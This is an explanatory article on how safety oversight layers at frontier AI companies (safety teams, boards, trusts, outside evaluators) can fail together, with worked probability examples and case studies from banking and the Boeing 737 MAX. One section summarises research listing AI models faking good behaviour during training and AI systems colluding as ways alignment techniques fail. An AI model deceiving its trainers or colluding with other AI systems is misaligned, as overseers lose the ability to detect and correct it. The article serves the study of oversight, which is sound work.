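# Correlated failure of safety teams, boards and external evaluators at frontier AI companies

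## Who oversees safety at a frontier AI company

A frontier AI company develops general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. Their models could help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, and some researchers expect that later models could escape human control. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to document how they manage such risks, but each company still mostly decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release.

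An oversight layer is a person or body meant to notice or stop an unsafe decision. A frontier AI company has several. Inside the company, a safety team tests models and builds safeguards, and an advisory group of senior staff turns the test results into a recommendation. Above management there may be a board-level safety committee, made up of directors, and a mission guardian, which is a foundation or trust that holds power over the company to protect its mission against investors' interests. External evaluators are outside organisations that test the company's models or review its safety practices.

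Frontier AI companies use several layers of safety oversight, such as safety teams, boards and external evaluators, because any one of them can miss something. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they miss different things, which depends on who appoints the people in each layer, what information they see, and who funds them.

### From the safety team to the outside evaluator

The safety team works most closely with the models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Under this policy, staff test new models for three kinds of dangerous ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up AI's own improvement. A model that crosses the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one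 that crosses "Critical" needs them during development. This pre-deployment evaluation supplies much of the evidence that other overseers rely on. But the testers are employees hired and paid by managers, and the power to hold a model back belongs to people above them in the company.

At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders from different departments who recommend what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that leadership can also decide without the group. The CEO, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on a release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

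Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who made the decision jointly with the CEO, but no standing advisory group. Staff could report breaches to this officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to directors. Anthropic has since issued a new version of the policy.

CEO Sam Altman sat on OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee until September 2024, when the company removed him and gave the committee the authority to delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University,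 sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer; the other three members also sat on the company's board in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026, also with only an observer's seat on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

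The Anthropic safety policy that Stelling and colleagues scored did not designate a risk committee. The nearest equivalent is the whole board, which approved the policy and received the test reports.

OpenAI's mission guardian is the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director of the company and owns 26% of its shares. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and many directors serve on both. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

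Anthropic's oversight body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has room for five trustees. They elect and can remove four of the company's seven directors, while the founders, with 50.1% of the shareholder vote, control the choice of the other three. Anthropic picked the first trustees. The sitting trustees elect their successors but must first consult the directors and the CEO, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to design the trust. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. They hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them. The board has a check on the trust for one designated seat of the four, where its nominating committee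 can refuse the trustees' choice and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the news site TechCrunch.

It is not clear that the trust can stop a release. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, it can stop company decisions. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker about seeing no explicit mandate for managers to defer even to the board on such a question. On the published terms, the trustees get advance notice of certain major board actions, but their main power is to elect directors, which is a slow way to stop a launch. That power was also weaker in October 2026, because one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant. Its directors made up three of the six sitting members,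 and the CEO could break a tie, as the pseudonymous writer loops pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) shortly before the company went public.

The last group is external evaluators. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent testing of early model versions before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned work from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and to non-public information about how it uses and monitors AI internally. The companies also approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

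In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting embedded assessors, evaluators whose staff work inside the company with continuing access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators only advise, but if their agreement lets them publish, they can embarrass a company that ignores them.

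| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Financial tie to the company | What it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams, both companies | Managers | Models and raw test results | Salaries | Nothing on their own authority |
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | OpenAI management | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Salaries | Nothing; it recommends |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Anthropic | The same kinds of report | Salary | A release, jointly with the CEO |
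| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | The Foundation's board | Whatever it requires management to report | Its parent body owns 26% of the company | Any release |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | What its directors and committee learn | Owns 26% of the company | Can replace every company director |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Sitting trustees | Safety reports; other information on request, with exceptions | Trustees hold no equity | Can replace four of seven directors |
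| External evaluators | The company, by agreement | What the company agrees to share | Varies with the agreement | Nothing; they advise |

The other three companies disclose less. The details here come from Stelling and colleagues' reading of their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils that reviewed its safety decisions, then replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". Meta mentions a leadership team and brings in outside experts "where relevant". xAI promises to protect whistleblowers, but between February and August 2025 it dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

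### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and most listed companies already divide up this kind of work using the three lines model, which its publisher, the Institute of Internal Auditors, called "three lines of defence" until 2020. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. Managers run both of these lines. The third line, internal audit, exists to check the work of the other two independently of management, and it reports to the board. External auditors and regulators stand outside the company.

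*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the scheme to an AI company. The first line would run from the leads of individual research projects up to the executive in charge of research or product. The second line would consist of a risk management team and the legal and compliance team, under a chief risk officer. Schuett leans against including the technical safety team in the second line, observing that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Existing roles can also be hard to place. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them.

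Schuett's main recommendation concerns the third line, internal audit. In 2022 the big technology companies had internal auditors who mostly neglected AI's risks to society, and the smaller research labs usually had no internal auditors at all. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from the executives they oversee, so they need a team inside the company that does not answer to management. Auditors call this role being the board's "eyes and ears". Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that such a team could receive reports from whistleblowers.

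Schuett favors using both internal and external audits. External auditors may lack context, companies hesitate to show them sensitive research, and their audits usually cover a single point in time. The second article lists the drawbacks of internal audit: it adds friction, senior managers can capture it, and it is only as good as the auditors' ability to spot ineffective practices.

The evidence for all this is thin, as Schuett admits. There seems to be no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. There is slightly more evidence for internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, for instance, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions of risk. The argument for an internal auditor at an AI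 company rests mostly on its considerable plausibility.

### What twelve companies have put in writing

The most detailed comparison of these arrangements is a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the risk-management group SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

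On governance alone, the same imaginary company would have scored 75%, while the median for real companies was 20%. This was the widest such gap in the study. The study suggests that the problem could be companies' failure to adopt existing practices. Board risk committees and internal audit, for example, have existed for decades in other industries. The table gives the results for the five best-known companies and two others that scored well on audit.

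| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 38% | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

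Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver described a proper board risk committee. External audit was more common but narrow. Anthropic scored 75% for a roughly annual third-party review of whether it had followed its procedures, but the review did not cover whether those procedures worked. No company committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

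These scores are for published documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Firms far from the frontier can also promise a lot while giving up little, according to the paper. Meta scored zero because its AI framework gives internal auditors no role. It may still have them, since Schuett found that all the big technology companies seemed to have some. OpenAI's committee had the strongest formal power to halt a release but, on paper, no internal auditor to tell it when to use that power.

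Some of this has changed since the study. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI now commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It will also formally assess the framework at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This assessment could serve some of the functions of internal audit if the people doing it report to the board and not to the managers whose work they assess. The embedded assessors also arrived after the study, but they strengthen outside scrutiny more than they make up for the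 missing third line.

### Failing together

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's technical safeguards as "defense in depth", meaning that if a model gets past one barrier, the next should catch it. The same reasoning supports having several layers of human oversight. Layers work best when their failures are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in the next more likely.

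Suppose someone with an early train to catch sets two plug-in alarm clocks and asks a flatmate to wake them if they sleep through the alarms. All three protections depend on the same power supply. If the power goes out overnight, both clocks stop, and the flatmate hears no alarm and sleeps on.

The power cut is a *common cause*, a condition that raises the chance of failure in several layers at once. At an AI company, it could be a release deadline that leaves everybody less time for review. The flatmate's silence is an example of *sequential dependence*, in which a later layer can act only on what an earlier layer passes on. Schuett cites an example from research on the three lines model, where second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Either mechanism can produce *correlated failure*, in which several layers fail together more often,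 and sometimes far more often, than they would if their failures were independent.

Before a major release at OpenAI, a safety team, the Safety Advisory Group, the CEO, a committee of directors and perhaps an outside evaluator may all look at the same model. They work towards the same launch date and get much of their information from tests run by the same employees. At Anthropic, under the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the board and the trust both received their safety reports from the two executives who had made the decision. It is therefore unclear whether these layers count as several protections or as one.

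## Why correlated failures undo the protection of extra layers

Arithmetic partly determines how much more protection several layers give than one. The worked example here uses invented numbers because nobody has measured how often a safety team or a board at an AI company misses a dangerous decision.

### Three layers and one deadline

Imagine that a safety team, a committee of directors and an outside evaluator each review every planned release, and that any one of them can stop it. When a release is dangerous, each layer misses the danger 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is the product of the separate chances:

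0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Three reviewers who each let through 100 of every 1,000 dangerous releases would together let through only one, if their failures were independent.

Now add a common cause. Pressure to launch is high 15% of the time, and each layer then misses the danger half the time. In the calm periods that make up the other 85%, each layer misses it 2.94% of the time. The average for each layer is the same as before:

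(0.15 × 0.5) + (0.85 × 0.0294) = 0.1, or 10%

An auditor who checked the layers one at a time would notice no change. To find how often all three miss the danger, multiply their failure rates within each kind of period and then take the weighted average:

(0.15 × 0.5³) + (0.85 × 0.0294³) = 0.0188, or 1.88%

That is about one dangerous release in 53, almost 19 times as many as with independent layers. For any number of layers n, the formula is

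P(all fail) = q·aⁿ + (1 − q)·bⁿ

where q is the share of the time when pressure is high, a is each layer's failure rate under pressure, and b is its failure rate in calm periods. (The formula still treats the layers as independent within each kind of period. If one layer's lapse also encourages another's, they will fail together more often than this.)

The joint rate rises because one layer's failure is now a sign that the others are more likely to fail too. Three quarters of each layer's misses happen in the 15% of the time when pressure is high. So if the safety team has missed a danger, the company is probably under pressure, and the committee has a 38% chance of missing it too, rather than the 10% chance it would have if the layers failed independently.

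Almost all joint failures happen under pressure. Even if the company made all three layers flawless in calm periods, the joint failure rate would still round to 1.88%. Good performance on an ordinary release is therefore weak evidence about releases made under pressure, which matter most.

The company might respond by adding a fourth layer exposed to the same pressure, which would halve the joint failure rate to 0.94%. An independent fourth layer would have cut the three-layer rate to a tenth of its value. The company would need eight exposed layers to get below the 0.1% that three independent layers achieve.

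Alternatively, the company could shield one of the existing three layers so that it misses the danger only 10% of the time under pressure. The rate at which all three miss it would then fall to 0.38%.

| Arrangement (illustrative numbers) | Chance that every layer misses the danger |
| --- | --- |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers exposed to the same pressure | 1.88% |
| Four layers exposed to the same pressure | 0.94% |
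| Three layers, one of them shielded | 0.38% |

The shielded layer helps even if it is no better a reviewer overall. If it misses the danger 10% of the time in calm periods too, its average is no better than before, but the joint rate is still 0.38%.

Shielding a layer reduces risk more than adding one only if the shielded layer's failure rate under pressure is below a² (25% here), the square of the unshielded layers' rate, ignoring the tiny contribution of calm periods. If pressure raised each unshielded layer's failure rate only to 20%, the shielded layer's rate would have to be below 4%, and adding a fourth layer might be easier.

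### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simpler way to allow for common causes. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes how they split a component's failures into two parts: a share β that comes from a common cause, such as vibration or poor maintenance, and a remainder that is random. In the basic version, every component fails when the common cause occurs, and the engineer ignores the chance that several fail independently at the same moment, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. If each component fails with probability p, then

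P(all fail) ≈ βp

If p is again 10% and a tenth of each layer's failures come from the common cause (β = 0.1), the joint failure rate is about 1%, ten times the rate for three independent layers. The random coincidences that the model leaves out would add only 0.07 percentage points. The shared-deadline example roughly corresponds to a β of 0.19. These values of β are illustrative too. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, engineers often estimate β from expert checklists about how a system is designed, run and maintained.

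Under this model, a fourth layer gives no protection against the common cause, because p and β do not change with the number of layers. In the deadline example, a fourth layer halved the joint failure rate, because each layer still had an even chance of holding under pressure. Which model fits better depends on how thoroughly the common cause disables the layers. Reviewers may still catch problems when rushed, but they cannot if they never hear about the AI model they are meant to review.

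### Warnings passed along a chain

Sequential dependence does damage even when nothing goes wrong in several places at once. Suppose a tester finds a dangerous ability and reports it to an advisory group, which reports to the CEO, who reports to the board. Each of these three links passes on 90% of the warnings it should. The share that reaches the board is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 72.9%

and the other 27.1% get lost. A fourth link would raise the loss to 34.4%. In general, k links that each pass on a share r of warnings lose 1 − rᵏ of them.

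These links have the same 10% failure rate as the three independent reviewers, but the chain is 271 times as likely to fail. It fails if any link does, whereas the review fails only if every reviewer does. The two arrangements can look alike on an organisation chart because both put several bodies between a dangerous model and the public.

Many real arrangements have a mix of independent and correlated failures. If a board and an outside evaluator both work only from the safety team's test results, and the tests miss a danger 10% of the time, then all three layers miss it at least 10% of the time. This is no better than having the safety team alone, however careful the board and evaluator are.

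### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known experimental test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote among their outputs. The hope is that different people will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students, 9 from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine.

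The 27 programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

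Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and on two of those tests eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed first all involved programs from both universities, which suggests that they didn't come from bad habits students picked up at one of them. The common faults also tended to be more obscure than the others. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but this can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults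 with others.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it fails. A majority vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time. They also cautioned that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others. Proponents of the method attacked the paper, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. Interest in the method has lately revived because AI has made extra programs cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

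Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who work separately can fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would get it wrong. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program. If a random input goes to two programs by randomly chosen programmers, then

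P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Independence would give p² alone. So programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%. The deadline example works the same way, with a much wider gap between conditions. Any given pair of the three layers fails together 3.8% of the time, compared with 1% if the layers were independent.

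Even a small amount of variation in how difficult inputs are can greatly reduce the benefit of adding programs. In one hypothetical case, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and a typical program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, having five programs vote would make them more than 100,000 times rarer. Voting actually makes them about 100 times rarer. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

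In AI oversight, a hard question can be a common cause of failure, just as a deadline can. If no existing test detects a model's dangerous ability, the safety team, the directors and the outside evaluator may all miss it, even if they have different employers and plenty of time.

It is less clear how far the experiment applies to AI companies. The students worked alone, while a company's executives, safety staff and directors talk to each other constantly, which suggests their mistakes would overlap more. But all 27 programs did the same job and were written from the same document. A director deciding whether a launch is wise and a tester probing a model for hacking skills are doing different jobs, so their blind spots could differ.

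### The same question about technical safeguards

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the technical methods for making AI systems safe share weaknesses. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, nine of the ten techniques would add no protection.

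They then judged seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as people intend, against seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers are unwilling to bear the technique's cost;
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
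- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table counts the verdicts in the paper's 2026 conference version.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 | 0 |
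| Learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts such as honesty inside the model | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result | 2 | 0 |
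| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

The techniques in the top three rows are cheap and fit easily into how companies train models today, but they are nearly redundant. All five conditions that may defeat human feedback may also defeat the other two, so a company that used all three would still be exposed to five of the seven. Debate and representation engineering share only one clear weakness, the risk that good behaviour carries over badly to new situations. By this count, using these two together protects a company better than using the three similar techniques.

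Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses by this count, but both are expensive or greatly reduce performance. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept these drawbacks for fear of falling behind.

This analysis rests on the reasoned judgment of two researchers, who call it exploratory. Some of their verdicts are also shaky. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to faked good behaviour and collusion, but their table lists neither as a weakness. Counting shared conditions also doesn't measure correlation, because it ignores how likely each condition is. The firmest result is probably that the three cheap techniques are similar, since they train models in the same way.

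### How an extra layer can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra layer can do harm, not just fail to help. The article is about guards at American nuclear sites, where officials rushed to add more after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It describes three ways redundancy can backfire.

One problem with extra layers is common-mode error, in which the added part creates a new way for the whole system to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of the jet engine. An extra engine may keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it may also explode or catch fire and destroy them. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777 rather than three or more. Similarly, an extra guard may be working for the attackers. In AI oversight,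 each additional body with access to an unreleased model is another place it could leak from.

Extra layers can also fail because of social shirking. Unlike spare engines, guards know about one another, and each may make less effort as a result. Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman suspects that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers, though that is only a guess.

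A little shirking can cancel the benefit of a new layer. The three independent layers in the earlier example each miss 10% of dangers, so all three miss the same danger 0.1% of the time. If adding a fourth independent layer leads everyone to relax, so that each layer now misses 18%, the joint failure rate is 0.18⁴, or about 0.105%, slightly worse than with three.

Sagan's last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they trust the backup. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal, or O-ring, backed up the first. But the cold stiffened both seals, so trust in the backup led them to launch in conditions that disabled it. Other accounts put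 more weight on pressure to launch, or on a culture at NASA that accepted risks unless someone could prove them extreme.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown what could happen but not how often it does. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard was 75% effective and each added guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six provided no protection. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard made the others 5% less effective in relative terms. The force's total effectiveness then rose to almost 100% and stayed there for any plausible number of guards. No public data could settle which assumption was more accurate.

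According to Bunn, extra guards can also make each other more effective. Guards at some nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might fight if there were more of them. The same could be true of oversight. A safety researcher who would not object alone to a launch may object if an outside evaluator has already raised concerns about it.

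Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. Common-mode error made security decline as the force grew, especially when managers' capacity to supervise it stayed fixed. Shirking wasted effort and made that problem worse, while overcompensation did not backfire by itself. Because the simulation mostly followed Sagan's hypotheses, it tests whether they are consistent with each other but doesn't show how real guards behave.

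Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) note in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that redundant components rarely fail independently, but that adding one usually still lowers the risk of failure.

### What the formulas leave out

In the worked example, any layer can stop a release. At real companies, outside evaluators can only advise, so a danger they find stops a release only if the company acts on it. Counting them as a separate barrier therefore overstates the protection.

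The formulas also assume that failures happen by chance. Bunn points out that guards face intelligent opponents who look for a plan the defenders have not thought of. An executive determined to launch could similarly look for a way around the safeguards, for example by choosing the evaluator least likely to object. Several layers might then fail together because someone arranged it, and nobody could predict this from their past record.

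Layers can also fail partially. A safety team may report a risk but understate it, and a committee may respond with a week's delay when the model needs a month of work. Small lapses like these can add up to a bad decision even though no single layer has clearly failed. But a layer that partially fails may still provide some protection, which a formula that counts only complete failures leaves out.

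Counting joint failures is unlikely to supply the missing numbers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence between programs that must almost never fail. The overseers in the example fail far more often than such programs, but there are far fewer decisions to learn from. Even after reviewing 50 dangerous releases, a company with the 1.88% joint failure rate would have a 39% chance of having stopped every one. In that case, its record would look the same as that of a company whose layers were independent.

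## How layered oversight failed in banking, aviation and auditing

Banks and aircraft makers have relied on layered oversight for much longer than AI companies have, and official inquiries have examined some cases in which several layers failed at once.

### British banks and the three lines

In 2012, after banks were found to have rigged the benchmark interest rate Libor, the UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), covers the 2008 financial crisis as well as later scandals over rigging and mis-selling. Bail-outs had cost taxpayers up to £133 billion at their peak, more than £2,000 for every person in the country.

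The banks had risk and compliance staff, internal auditors and non-executive directors, and shareholders and regulators watched them from outside. But nearly everyone stood to gain from the boom, at least in the short run. The commission concluded that bankers, regulators, auditors, rating agencies and governments had all created pressure "in the same, and wrong, direction".

Bankers collected bonuses before the long-term results of their decisions were clear. Risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge them, and some of the executives who best understood the risks had no way to raise them with the board. Non-executive directors had neither the capacity nor the incentive to question management. Big institutional shareholders had reasons to favour risky strategies that paid off quickly. Regulators concentrated on detailed rules and took narrow compliance as evidence of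 prudence, while governments were overly impressed by the promise of growth and tax revenue.

Many banks had adopted the three lines model with regulators' encouragement. The commission thought the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibility became blurred, and much of the work turned into box-ticking, as staff followed the process without using their judgement. When things went wrong, senior executives pleaded ignorance or, if that was implausible, said that everyone had agreed to the decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission called this second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it. It resembles the social shirking that Sagan feared among guards.

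It is unclear how many of the banks that failed in 2008 had three working lines. According to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history of the model by the risk-software company Protecht, Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted it. But Schuett reports that the model became far more popular after the crisis, when regulators began recommending it. The commission's evidence is therefore stronger on the shared pressure than on the model.

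### Credit ratings that the seller pays for

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower or a security is to default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities, and the agencies gave many of these their top grade. They treated the mortgages as more independent than they were, reasoning that a bundle was safe because few homeowners would default at the same time. When house prices fell across the United States, a great many homeowners defaulted at once.

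In theory, an investor who bought such a security had several protections: the bank that assembled it, the agency that graded it, the investor's own checks, and the regulators who supervised banks and investors. The issuer, which sold the security, usually paid the agency for the grade. Three agencies dominated the market. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that issuers were often unwilling to deal with more than these three, and that many believed investors wanted ratings from well-known firms.

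Investors and regulators then relied on the ratings as a shorthand for risk, so a mistaken rating could get past both. The commission thought the agencies' conflict of interest would have mattered less if people had treated a rating as just another opinion.

The commission did not show that the payments caused the bad ratings. It reported the conflict of interest as a "widely held" view. The agencies may instead have made an honest mistake. The commission found that senior managers and regulators had put too much faith in mathematical risk models they did not understand, and the agencies might have trusted similar models even if investors had paid them. In that case, the common cause was a hard question that almost everyone got wrong, as in Knight and Leveson's software experiment, and changing who paid the agencies would not have removed it.

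External auditors, who are also paid by the company they examine, did no better. They had a duty to give shareholders accurate information but did not act decisively to expose the risks throughout the banks' expansion.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

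The common cause was competition. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing felt strong pressure to respond quickly and cheaply to a rival aircraft, the Airbus A320neo. The MAX programme had a countdown clock. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that specialist engineers had been ignored during certification, and the committee's report describes "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff.

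Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the chief project engineer approved the software without fully understanding it. Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

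Much of the next layer of oversight also consisted of Boeing employees. Under a programme that Congress had mandated, the FAA delegated part of its certification work to authorised Boeing staff. They were supposed to represent the regulator, but the committee found several cases in which they failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes decided in Boeing's favour after its own inspectors had recommended otherwise.

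Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety until 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 a Delaware judge cited this gap in a ruling that let shareholders sue the directors.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. In March 2019 MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

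Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the system was broken, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice.

The report is limited as evidence because Democratic staff wrote it and because not every failure it describes came from Boeing's schedule. For example, the mechanic who fitted Lion Air's faulty sensor the day before the crash supplied photographs of the repair that showed a different aeroplane. Shared pressure seems to have disabled several protections, so ordinary mistakes were then enough to cause a disaster. Delegation can't be the whole explanation either, because it is nearly universal in aircraft manufacturing and most certified aircraft do not crash.

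### How defences wear away together

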